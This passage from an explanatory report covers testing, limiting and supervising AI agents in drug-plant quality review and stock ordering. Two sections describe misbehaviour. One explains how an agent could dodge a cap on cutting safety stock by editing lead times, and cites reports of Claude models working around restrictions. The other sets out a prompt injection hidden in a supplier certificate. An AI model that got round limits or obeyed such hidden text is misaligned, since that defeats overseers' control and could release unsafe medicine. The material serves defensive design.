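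The agent must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Few companies have measured their reviewers' error rate, so the plant first has to test its own staff. It can give the reviewers and the agent the same set of deviations, without telling the reviewers which ones are serious. A small difference in results, such as the reviewers catching 90 out of 100 serious deviations and the agent catching 93, may be due to chance.

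The plant should also test reviewers working with the agent, because that is how it will use the agent at first. The reviewers and the agent may catch more together than either would alone, or the reviewers may stop looking for anything the agent didn't mention.

*Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, from the engineering society ISPE, lists further measures, including the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a model gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It is a reasonable check on probabilities, but it can mislead when bad batches are rare. If 2 percent of a plant's batches are bad, a model that gives every batch a 2 percent chance of being bad gets an excellent-looking score of 0.0196 without distinguishing any batch from another. ISPE also suggests measuring whether outputs are relevant and coherent, but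 a summary can meet both criteria and still omit a critical detail.

### How many bad batches does a test need?

PIC/S wants enough test data in every subgroup to calculate the measures with "adequate statistical confidence". This is the hardest requirement to meet for bad batches.

If an agent misses a share m of bad batches, its chance of catching all n bad batches in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. To support a miss rate below m with 95 percent confidence, the test must be big enough that an agent with a miss rate of m would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect result:

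(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

| Miss rate to rule out | Bad batches needed, with no miss | Batches of history, if 2% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

A plant that makes 1,000 batches a year and rejects 20 of them would need about 15 years of records to support a claim that an agent misses less than 1 percent of rejected batches. An agent that catches all 20 in one year of records could still have a miss rate of up to 14 percent. The same applies to Enveda's checker, which found all 11 known issues in one set of records. Even if it had found them all in a single run, the result would only rule out a miss rate above about 24 percent.

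A test that allows no misses also fails many good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 bad batches. The plant can allow one miss, but it then needs 473 bad batches for the same confidence. The plant must choose between these tests beforehand, because adding cases after a miss until the agent passes would make an unsafe agent more likely to pass.

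Running the agent ten times on 30 faulty batches still tests it on only 30 cases. The repeated runs show how much its answers vary, but not how it would handle a fault that isn't among the 30. Good batches are plentiful, so the plant can measure false alarms within months.

### Seeded errors and synthetic records

Testers can make up for the lack of bad batches by seeding errors, or putting known faults into copies of good records. They might delete a weight check, replace the current specification with last year's, or file a deviation under the machine instead of the batch. A small team could produce 299 such records in weeks. Because the testers know where each fault is, they don't have to label the records using past release decisions, which may have been wrong. PIC/S wants labels to be highly accurate and suggests having several experts or a laboratory test confirm them.

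However, the result applies only to faults like the seeded ones. If testers mostly delete entries, the test measures how well the agent notices missing entries. A real fault usually leaves other traces too, such as a late timestamp or a second note, which can make it easier or harder to find. Testers should draw faults from the plant's own past deviations and recalls, mix them with untouched records, and report the catch rate for each type of fault.

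Synthetic records, which software writes in full, can cover events that the plant has never had. But a language model that writes them will probably produce tidier text than a tired operator does, and it may describe faults in the terms that the agent recognises best. PIC/S doesn't recommend generating test data and expects full justification from anyone who does so. Synthetic records are better suited to finding weaknesses than to proving a low miss rate, since even one missed fault in an artificial record is informative.

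### Where language models have trouble with the draft

A company can describe an agent's task, define subgroups and set pass marks whether or not the agent contains a language model. The clauses on independent test data, recorded reasons and confidence are harder to meet.

The cases used to test a model must not be used to build it. PIC/S wants companies to restrict access to the test cases, log who opens them, and keep anyone who has seen them from working on the model's training. If that isn't possible, those people may work on the training only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the test cases. Drapeau thinks a drug maker can't prove that the test cases are independent of the training data if it can't inspect that data.

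That is true of old records, but the draft allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. If the supplier fixed the model in June, a deviation from September can't have been in its training data. The company has to confirm that the supplier hasn't changed the model since, and the contract should stop the supplier from training the next version on the test cases. The drawback is that recent records contain even fewer bad batches than the full history.

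The plant's own staff can also spoil the test by reusing its cases. When the agent fails a case, an engineer may rewrite its instructions and try again. After ten rounds, the instructions fit those test cases, and a good score is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next deviation. PIC/S wants a record of how often the company has used each set of test data. A plant should use one set to adjust the agent and keep another for a final test.

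PIC/S points to techniques such as SHAP and LIME for recording the reasons behind a model's output. These estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a person then reviews whether those parts are relevant. At the European drug maker, such a review might have shown that the tool relied on words like "sterile". A language model's own explanation may not give the real reason for its output, but a company can log which documents the agent opened, which passages it quoted and which actions it took.

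Testers can also investigate the reasons for an agent's decisions by changing one detail at a time. A deviation's severity class should usually rise if its location changes from the warehouse to the sterile filling room, but stay the same if only the operator's name changes. These tests don't explain a particular decision, but they can show, without relying on the agent's own explanation, that it ignores relevant details or responds to irrelevant ones.

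A language model's confidence scores are hard to trust, so the company may need fixed rules to trigger the draft's "undecided" outcome, for example when a required field is empty, the site is new or two runs give different results.

The test plan must also define how to count undecided cases. Out of 50 serious deviations, an agent might mark 30 as undecided, catch 19 and miss one. Its miss rate is 2 percent of all the serious deviations, or 5 percent of those it decided. A vendor will naturally quote the lower figure. Neither figure shows how much work the agent leaves for people, so the plant also needs the share of undecided cases.

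### Running the tests

PIC/S requires an approved test plan that sets out the steps, the measures and how to calculate them. If the model misses a pass mark or the testers leave out some of the data, the company has to investigate and justify the failure or omission. For an agent, the expected result should cover actions as well as the answer. In a test of the drifting press, the agent might have to open one deviation, class it as major and block the correct batch, without changing any other record. The testers should run the test on copies of the plant's systems, because a mistake would otherwise block real goods.

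The testers should also check everything that feeds the model. Some language models answer from documents that software retrieves for them. For these systems, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* that the checks should cover how the company selects, loads, prepares and retrieves the documents, as well as the text the model writes.

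Köllisch would validate such systems statistically, as drug makers already do for people who inspect vials by eye. In the Knapp test, several inspectors look at the same mixed set of good and defective vials many times. The vials they reject at least seven times out of ten form a reference group. A new inspection machine must reject that group at least as reliably as the people did. A plant could test an agent in much the same way by running both the agent and its reviewers through a set of seeded batch records several times.

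Repeated runs matter even for easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related questions. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every related question, their average fell to 85.8 percent, and the best model reached 92.4 percent.

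These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in a trial group had already got wrong, and they didn't let the models use tools. Still, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved misreading something in an image, which is a concern for any plant that scans handwritten records. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly in only about 82 percent of runs.

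### How thorough do the tests have to be?

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives guidance on how much testing different software needs, though it is written for medical devices, not medicines. It replaced a version from September 2025 and explicitly covers AI tools. The guidance calls a software function "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. These functions deserve more rigorous testing.

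One of the examples is planning software that automatically restocks materials. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the risk is intermediate, because that person should notice a wrong delivery. If the software also does the check, the risk is high. An agent may therefore need much more testing after a company removes a human check, even if the agent itself has not changed.

For high-risk functions, the FDA describes scripted tests, which have written steps and expected results and are repeated in various scenarios. For other functions, unscripted testing may be enough. Experienced testers then try whatever they think might break the software. The FDA allows either method at any level of risk. An agent needs both, because testers can compare versions by running the same scripts on each, and someone who has investigated deviations for 20 years will think of cases that no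 script includes.

The FDA's examples could also lead a company to test a routing agent too lightly. The FDA lists the routing of corrective actions and the automated logging of complaints as generally not high-risk, which makes sense for software that moves a case along a fixed path. But it considers it high-risk when the same kind of system prompts staff to decide whether they need to correct or remove a product that has already left the company. A routing agent can prevent that prompt by wrongly classing a complaint as cosmetic, so it should undergo the more rigorous tests.

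### Testing an ordering agent in a simulated supply chain

Past records are a poor test for an agent that orders stock, because each order changes the situation in which it places the next one. A simulation can show these effects. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), language models ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 rounds. Customers bought about 12 units per round, and an order normally took three rounds to arrive. Companies could not borrow money or order more than one truckload of 60 units. Software blocked and recorded any attempt to break these limits. The agents could post public messages, but the rules forbade side payments and agreements that hurt customers.

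Amar tested three small models on three random draws of customer demand. Each model played every draw twice, once in normal conditions and once with a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three rounds. Amar compared the models with two simple ordering rules. "Pass-through" orders exactly what the company's customer has just ordered, while the textbook policy orders up to a target based on a forecast. The table shows the variance of orders divided by the variance of customer demand in the games without a fire.

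| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Textbook policy | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Most of the swings came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then bought a large lot, although a single large order saved them nothing. They still filled at least 94 percent of demand in every game, so a test that only measured customer service would have missed the swings. Comparing the agents with simple rules is just as important, because the simplest rule, pass-through, filled every customer order even during the fire. It might have done much worse with less steady demand.

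The agents rarely broke the rules. The software blocked between one and seven of each model's 288 decisions, nearly always because the company couldn't pay, and no agent proposed a side payment. Amar had told the agents that the game recorded violations, so the result may not hold for agents that don't expect anyone to check.

In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed because an answer ran past the length limit or the service refused the request. The simulation recorded each failure as both an order for zero units and a broken rule. Without a separate count of these failures, Amar would have reported technical faults as the models' decisions. Even with a longer limit, in seven later cases DeepSeek used all of it on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer.

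The same mistake would be worse in a quality system. If an agent's search for open deviations times out and the software records "none found", the batch appears to have no open deviations. Testers should therefore cut connections, delay answers and return empty files on purpose, then check that the agent reports a failure and passes the case to a person.

Amar also repeated some games with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one pair of games with no failed requests, the variance ratio for the supplier's orders was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second, almost 17 times as high. Small early differences grow as they pass up the chain, as in agent bullwhip. Repetition also changed the conclusion about the fire, which seemed to multiply the swings in Luna's factory orders almost sixfold in one set of games but to have no effect in the other, although failed requests had distorted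 some of the games used for comparison. A ratio calculated from 12 rounds is also noisy, and three demand draws per condition are too few to judge how a model responds to a fire.

A company can calculate how many simulated games it needs from the spread in a first batch. To estimate an average cost to within 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, it needs roughly

number of games = (1.96 × coefficient of variation / 0.10)²

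The models that Long and colleagues tested in the Beer Game had coefficients of variation from 26 to 52 percent, so testing them takes 26 to 104 games. A company that wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than one game in 100 ends in a long stockout needs more, 299 games without one. Simulated games are cheap enough for that, since Amar's whole experiment cost less than a dollar in model fees.

Replaying the plant's own history makes the simulation more realistic, but a language model's training data may already cover that history. In a replay of 2021, the agent may order early because its training data described that year's port delays, and it won't have such information about future delays. Changing the dates and company names makes this less likely. Invented disruptions avoid the problem, as long as the test designers include some that the agent's developers didn't prepare for.

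### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the agent works on live data, but its output has no effect. Staff make the real decisions, and the company compares the agent's decisions with theirs. This tests the agent on the real mixture of badly written notes, missing files and urgent cases. The cases are also new, which solves much of the problem of getting independent test data.

Reviewers should decide each case before they see the agent's output. Otherwise they may follow it, and their agreement won't be independent evidence that the agent was right. When a reviewer and the agent disagree, another person should judge the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. Some of the cases where they agree also need a second review, because both may have missed the same thing.

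Shadow operation is a slow way to test an agent on rare problems. If the plant has 80 deviations a month and four are serious, collecting 59 serious ones takes about 15 months. Even if the agent caught all 59, the result would only support a miss rate below 5 percent. The plant can shorten the wait by adding seeded cases to the agent's queue, but it should report those results separately.

Shadow operation also can't show the consequences of an agent's stock decisions, because they never take effect. Suppose the agent would have cut the safety stock in March, but the planner left it alone. When a June delivery arrives late, the agent works with the planner's full shelves, not the empty ones its own setting would have produced, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Shadow operation can reveal whether the agent reads lead times and units correctly, but the company needs a simulation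 to find out whether the agent's orders would start to swing.

### From shadow operation to limited release

The first release should cover a small part of the job in which errors are easy to reverse. The deviation agent might start with one site and one type of machine, with a person approving every class it assigns. The company could later let the agent raise a class without approval, but only people could lower one. The company should decide beforehand which results would justify each step and which would require a return to shadow operation.

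When a person must approve each release, the result depends on how well reviewers catch the agent's errors. If the agent misses 5 percent of serious deviations and reviewers catch 80 percent of those misses, 1 percent get through. If they catch only 20 percent, 4 percent get through. Under the draft annex, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the decision. PIC/S then wants the company to monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records, and the company may have to check every output. Consultant Sachin Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that, in his experience, this oversight is harder than testing the model, because most teams know far more about testing software than about proving that a person reviews consistently.

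Drapeau suggests testing a reviewer and an agent together, much as sterile manufacturers test their filling process. Before a plant fills a sterile medicine, its operators run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in which microbes would grow. The run tests the room, the equipment and the people together, and one operator's poor technique can make it fail. For an agent, Drapeau would check whether the reviewer can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, an agent that has gone beyond its intended use, or a changed fact under realistic time pressure.

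A pass would apply only to that person, using that version of the system for that task. This standard is demanding because a new model version could require retesting every reviewer. A practical compromise would be to give reviewers a short set of seeded cases after each update, and a full test if the results get worse.

### Industry guides and safety cases

Drug makers commonly use ISPE's GAMP guides to validate software, and the FDA's guidance for device makers refers to the main one. ISPE (2025) added a guide to AI in July 2025, the same month that European regulators published their draft annex. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025) explains that the guide covers testing for both the model and the complete system. The guide calls for people to judge whether the system is usable and suitable, in addition to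 measuring its performance. It also covers models that keep learning during use, which the draft annex would bar from critical work.

*VITAL* (2026) proposes a framework specifically for agents in drug development and clinical trials, drawing on published research, regulations, standards and expert interviews. A framework can help a company plan its tests, but the company still needs results for its own agent. Published tests of batch-record agents provide little evidence, since those by Enveda and by Agarwal and colleagues used four sets of records in total, far short of 299 bad batches.

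With so little data on rare errors, a company has to combine several kinds of evidence. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the explosion that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform.

For the deviation agent, the main claim might be that using it doesn't make the plant more likely to overlook a serious deviation. That claim depends on smaller ones: the agent catches at least as many serious deviations as the reviewers do, the reviewers catch most of its misses, a technical failure always sends the case to a person, and any change to the model leads to new tests. Each needs its own evidence, such as seeded cases, the reviewer tests or a log of tests in which connections were deliberately broken.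 If the reviewers' results come only from the day shift, the argument lacks evidence for the night shift, and a critical reader can find that gap more easily when the claims are laid out this way than in a folder of test reports.

A safety case can also end up justifying a decision the company has already made. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company could make the same mistake with an agent that has run for a year without a complaint. Someone outside the project should try to disprove the safety case before the quality unit accepts it.

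## How is an agent limited and supervised once it is running?

Tests show how an agent performed when it was tested. After release, products, suppliers and sometimes the model change, and reviewers get used to approving the agent's work. A plant therefore needs limits that hold even when the agent is wrong, and must keep checking both the agent and the people who approve its output.

### What each control catches

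The systems an agent uses should enforce its limits, because the model may not follow a limit that appears only in its written instructions.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any change the agent would make to a record | A wrong summary that leads a person to make the change |
| Separate rights to propose and execute | Changes that nobody approved | A bad proposal that someone approves out of habit |
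| Cap on the size and frequency of stock changes | Unit errors and sudden overreactions | A small error in the same direction every month |
| Mandatory hold | Release of a batch with a missing test or an open deviation | A problem that nobody recorded, or that someone closed as minor |
| Delayed execution | Errors that somebody notices during the delay | Errors that take longer to show, such as too little stock |
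| Rollback | Wrong settings and classifications | Effects outside the software, such as shipped packs or orders that nobody placed |
| Audit trail | Nothing at the time, but it later shows which decisions an error affected | Errors that nobody looks for |

The most detailed official advice on access is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller of a tablet press. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it applies to factories. CISA prefers that the factory network send copies of its data out to the AI system, so the agent has no standing connection into the network. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't use it to reach the press.

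A plant can separate the right to propose changes from the right to execute them by having the agent write proposals to a queue. A small conventional program checks each proposal against the limits, confirms that it has approval and makes the change, so the agent never holds the password for the planning system. The agent also needs its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, as CISA recommends. If it works under a planner's account, nobody can tell later which changes the planner made.

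The limits on an agent's change should depend on whether it makes operations more or less cautious. The agent may place a hold, but only the quality unit should lift one. A cut in safety stock can wait two working days before it takes effect, but a hold must take effect at once, before the lorry leaves. The delay should be counted in working days because a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday, before anybody has read the proposed change.

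### Ten percent a month

Suppose an agent may change the safety stock of the niche medicine described earlier by at most 10 percent a month. The safety stock is 2,490 packs, which gives the plant a 5 percent risk of running out in each order cycle. After a quiet year, the agent makes the largest permitted cut every month.

| Monthly cuts | Safety stock | Total cut | Risk of running out per cycle |
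|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,490 packs | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 2,240 packs | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 1,820 packs | 27% | 12% |
| 6 | 1,320 packs | 47% | 19% |
| 12 | 700 packs | 72% | 32% |

Three cuts leave 0.9³, or 0.729, of the original level. No single change breaks the rule, but together they more than double the risk.

The long lead time hides the damage from cutting safety stock. The first cut makes the next order smaller, but that order arrives three months later, and by then the agent has made three cuts. The months without a stockout seem to show that the cuts were safe, but none of the cuts had yet affected the stock on hand.

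The plant therefore also needs a cumulative limit, such as never letting the safety stock fall more than 15 percent below the level a planner last approved. Under that limit, the agent could make the first cut but not the second, and the risk could not rise above about 8 percent. The reference level should change only when a person approves a new one, because a limit based on the stock level a year ago would let the agent cut 15 percent every year.

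How much the agent can cut also depends on how the monthly cap is worded. If the cap applies to each change, with no limit on frequency, the agent can make ten cuts in a day. If it applies to each calendar month, the agent can cut once on January 31 and again on February 1, for a total reduction of 19 percent in two days. A rule that compares each new level with the highest level of the past 30 days prevents both.

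Caps can also block a change that the plant needs. If the supplier becomes less reliable and the standard deviation of the lead time rises from 15 to 25 days, the formula gives a safety stock of about 4,120 packs. An agent that can raise the stock by only 10 percent a month needs six months to reach that level. A request above the cap should therefore go to a planner instead of failing, and the agent should be free to restore the last approved level at once. In the Beer Game, a budget cap worked well against panic orders, but a cap on changes cannot stop an agent from leaving the stock alone when it should raise it.

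### When an agent works around a limit

A cap on changes to one field does not limit changes to the others. The planning system reorders the niche medicine when stock, including packs on order, falls to 11,490 packs. This reorder point is the sum of the safety stock and the 9,000 packs of expected demand during the 90-day lead time. An agent that has already cut the safety stock by the monthly limit could change the lead time to 80 days. That would lower the reorder point by 1,000 packs, about 40 percent of the safety stock, without changing the safety-stock field.

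An agent given a goal such as "reduce inventory" may work around a limit on one field by changing another that affects the same result, even without bad intent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The cases had minimal real-world impact and came from the company's own evaluations and internal use, not from factories. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the opportunity instead of relying on another instruction.

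A plant can cap the reorder point and deny the agent permission to edit lead times. It should also log every blocked action. One blocked request may be a harmless mistake, but if the agent then tries to get the same result another way, the software should end the run and pass the case to a person.

### The bargain in draft Annex 22

For many decisions, the main control is a person who approves the agent's proposal. Draft Annex 22's clauses on human review are a good guide to what approval involves, even for language models.

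In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari interprets clauses 3.3 and 10.5 as letting a company test the model less if it monitors the reviewer more. Clause 3.3 also requires the intended-use description to state the reviewer's responsibilities. Under clause 10.5, how much of the output a person has to check depends on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

Relying on human review in place of better testing is sound only if reviewers catch the errors that testing would have prevented. In the earlier example, an agent missed 5 percent of serious deviations, and reviewers had to catch 80 percent of those misses to reduce the share missed to 1 percent. PIC/S sets no minimum catch rate for reviewers, so a company could train them and record every approval without knowing whether they catch any errors.

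### How well do people catch an AI's errors?

In the experiment closest to factory work, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly checked first, with the defects it found marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot.

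That is 66 percent of the robot's misses. At this rate, 1.7 percent of serious deviations would get past both the agent and the reviewer in the example, instead of 1 percent. The students who worked after the robot still searched almost the whole board and took their time, so Cymek and colleagues suspect that they looked less attentively. A plant that monitors its reviewers by the minutes they spend or the pages they open would not notice this.

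Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The results show that experience reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The figures don't predict what would happen in a plant, because the suggestions were staged and few companies would keep a product that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

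*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results for people who used an AI tool to check court files against a list of legal requirements, a task that resembles reviewing a batch record. The reviewers followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from following its correct advice than they lost from following its errors. The tool was also more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so reviewing without it would have been worse.

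*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. The participants' motivation may explain part of the difference, since many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of over-reliance was much weaker among experts doing their real work. This is encouraging for a quality unit, although an expert who approves 40 proposals in one afternoon may behave more like the online workers.

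People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other, and both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test problems that the AI fails to mention, which are the bigger concern in a batch record.

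### Designs that keep the reviewer useful

One way to reduce over-reliance on the agent is to have reviewers judge the case before they see its proposal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which asking people to decide first had this effect. This takes a minute or two for a short deviation report, but a batch record has to be read in full, so the agent saves no time. A plant can reserve this method for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

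The plant should then store the reviewer's first answer, the agent's proposal and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends for doctors. These records show how often the agent led the reviewer to correct a wrong answer and how often it led the reviewer to abandon a right one. The approval rate alone is not enough, because a rate of 98 percent could result from either an excellent agent or an inattentive reviewer.

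An easier option is to show the reviewer the agent's evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people who checked facts with an AI assistant, in cases where the model had low confidence. When the model's hidden verdict was correct, seeing only the evidence it had found raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy did not change significantly. Displays that helped more when the model was right also reduced accuracy more when it was wrong. For the drifting press, the agent could show the tablet weights, the log entry and two earlier cases, and leave the class blank. The reviewer still depends on the agent to find the right evidence, so this design does little to protect against omissions.

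Showing people more than one answer seems to help less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two likeliest answers gained 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but had no significant gain when it was wrong. Explanations have mixed effects. In one study cited by *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact line in the batch record makes checking that easy, unlike a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

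The design of the approval screen also affects how well reviewers supervise the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. If approving a proposal takes one click and rejecting it opens a form with six required fields, the plant is encouraging its reviewers to approve.

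In sampled double review, a second person judges a sample of the finished cases again. If each person finds 70 percent of the errors in those cases and the two work independently, together they find 91 percent, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs of people who searched images for rare targets. Second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs did better than single inspectors either way, but hiding the first result keeps the second check closer to independent.

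Sampling finds patterns better than it protects individual batches. Suppose the agent classifies 60 deviations a month as minor, two of them wrongly, and a second reviewer rereads six at random. The sample has a 19 percent chance of including at least one of the two, so the reviewer would take about five months on average to find the first error. A plant can do better by sampling more heavily from sterile areas, new products and sites with few cases.

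Planted errors directly measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airport scanners insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert to targets they almost never see. A manufacturer could add false proposals to the review queue, for example one that classes a serious deviation as minor, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. The planted cases must be copies that can never reach the live quality system, because a fake deviation in a real batch record would be a data integrity problem.

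*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test has to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Each reviewer is also tested on only a few planted errors, so if one catches 16 of 20 in a year, the measured catch rate is 80 percent but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The plant can pool the results of all its reviewers to judge the review process, but should be slow to judge any one reviewer.

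These designs work best together. A reasonable start for a routing agent would be to show reviewers the evidence without a proposed class for anything that might be serious, reread a blind sample of minor cases, and plant a few errors each month. Training still matters. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) found that testers with extra background knowledge were better at resisting the AI's errors.

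### Monitoring inputs and results

Reviewing cases one at a time misses some errors. At the drug maker whose tool underrated deviations from a packaging site, each classification seemed plausible on its own. Clauses 10.3 and 10.4 of the draft therefore require companies to monitor the model's performance regularly and to check whether its inputs still match the intended use.

Monitoring an agent's inputs gives earlier warning than checking its decisions, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Software can count forms with a new layout, words that have rarely appeared in the agent's inputs, and reports from sites, machines or products that were not in the tests. For a stock agent, it can compare the lead times in the planning system with actual delivery dates. When inputs change, the old test results may no longer apply, though the agent may still be right.

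Performance is harder to monitor because the plant learns late whether a decision was right, so it has to track indirect measures such as the share of cases in each class. CISA gives the example of statistical process control, which flags outputs outside their normal range. Suppose a site reports 80 deviations a month and the agent usually classes 20 percent as major or critical. That is 16 cases, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a month with five or fewer is more than three standard deviations below normal and worth checking.

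The same method is slow at a site with only eight deviations a month. A month without a major case happens by chance about one time in six, while three in a row happen only about one time in 200. A small site therefore needs several months of data to detect a pattern, and it relies more on the blind sample until then.

### When the supplier updates the model

Clause 10.1 would put the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. The company would have to document any change, decide whether to retest, and fully justify a decision not to. This includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, so a new style of vial could require retesting a camera system. An agent's written instructions, its tools and the documents it searches should also count as parts of the system.

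Clause 10.2 requires measures to detect unauthorised changes. This is difficult when a supplier runs the model on its own computers. The contract should keep the model version fixed, require notice of any update and let the old and new versions run side by side for a while. A plant usually can't keep the old version forever, because suppliers retire their models.

The plant should compare two versions of an agent case by case rather than by overall score, and tell reviewers what has changed. Both versions might catch 95 of 100 seeded faults but miss a different five, and reviewers who have learned where the old version is weak would then look in the wrong places. The plant can also run a small fixed set of cases every day. A language model's wording will vary, but a sudden drop in the number of faults it catches may indicate an unannounced update.

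CISA recommends that customers ask vendors for version numbers, for notice when the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and for a way for operators to switch off AI features themselves. Azad at Pfizer told Pharmaceutical Online that routine use should begin only once the company has defined the model version, how it will handle exceptions and monitor the tool, and a plan for retiring it.

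### Instructions hidden in a supplier's document

An agent that reads documents from outside the company may follow instructions contained in them, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can confuse the two. CISA lists attacks that exploit this, called prompt injection, among the security risks of AI in operational technology, and warns that manipulation can bypass guardrails.

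Suppose a supplier's certificate for a lot of active ingredient contains a message to any software reading the file, written in tiny white letters on a white background, that the quality unit has already approved the lot and no deviation is needed. A person would see an ordinary certificate, but an agent with permission to update the lot's status might release the lot because of the hidden message.

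The best defence is to separate reading the certificate from acting on it. One model, with no access to other systems, extracts a fixed list of values from the certificate, such as the lot number and the purity. Conventional software then checks that each value has the right format and lies in a possible range. The agent that can open a case or propose a status receives only those values, so the hidden sentence does not reach it.

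A false number in the correct format still gets through, as it would with a human reader. The plant's defenses are its own identity test and periodic checks of the supplier's results. False numbers can also come from the supplier rather than a hacker. If a supplier states a lead time of 120 days instead of 90, an agent that uses that figure raises the reorder point of the niche medicine by 3,000 packs, and the supplier gets a larger order. The agent should calculate lead times from the plant's own delivery records, and a person should investigate any large difference from the supplier's figure.

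CISA also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The advice concerns physical safety around equipment, so it applies to an agent that decides whether a press may run with its guard open, but it doesn't settle whether an agent may help review a batch.

### Working without the agent

Eventually the agent will fail, the supplier will withdraw the model or the plant will stop trusting it. CISA wants operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation or manual work. For a routing agent, the triggers might be one missed critical deviation, a low detection rate for errors planted to test it or an unexplained change in the model.

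The safest fallback when an agent fails depends on the decision. A batch of medicine stays in quarantine until somebody releases it, so a failed review agent causes delay but no false release. Stock settings should return to the last level a planner approved, since the agent's last setting may be part of the problem, and a planner should review the agent's open orders. Losing the routing agent is the most dangerous because its failure looks the same as a week with few quality problems. A separate timer should send a person every case that nobody has classified within, say, four hours.

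An agent can also stop halfway through a task, for example after opening a deviation but before blocking the batch. The log needs to list unfinished tasks so that staff can complete or reverse them.

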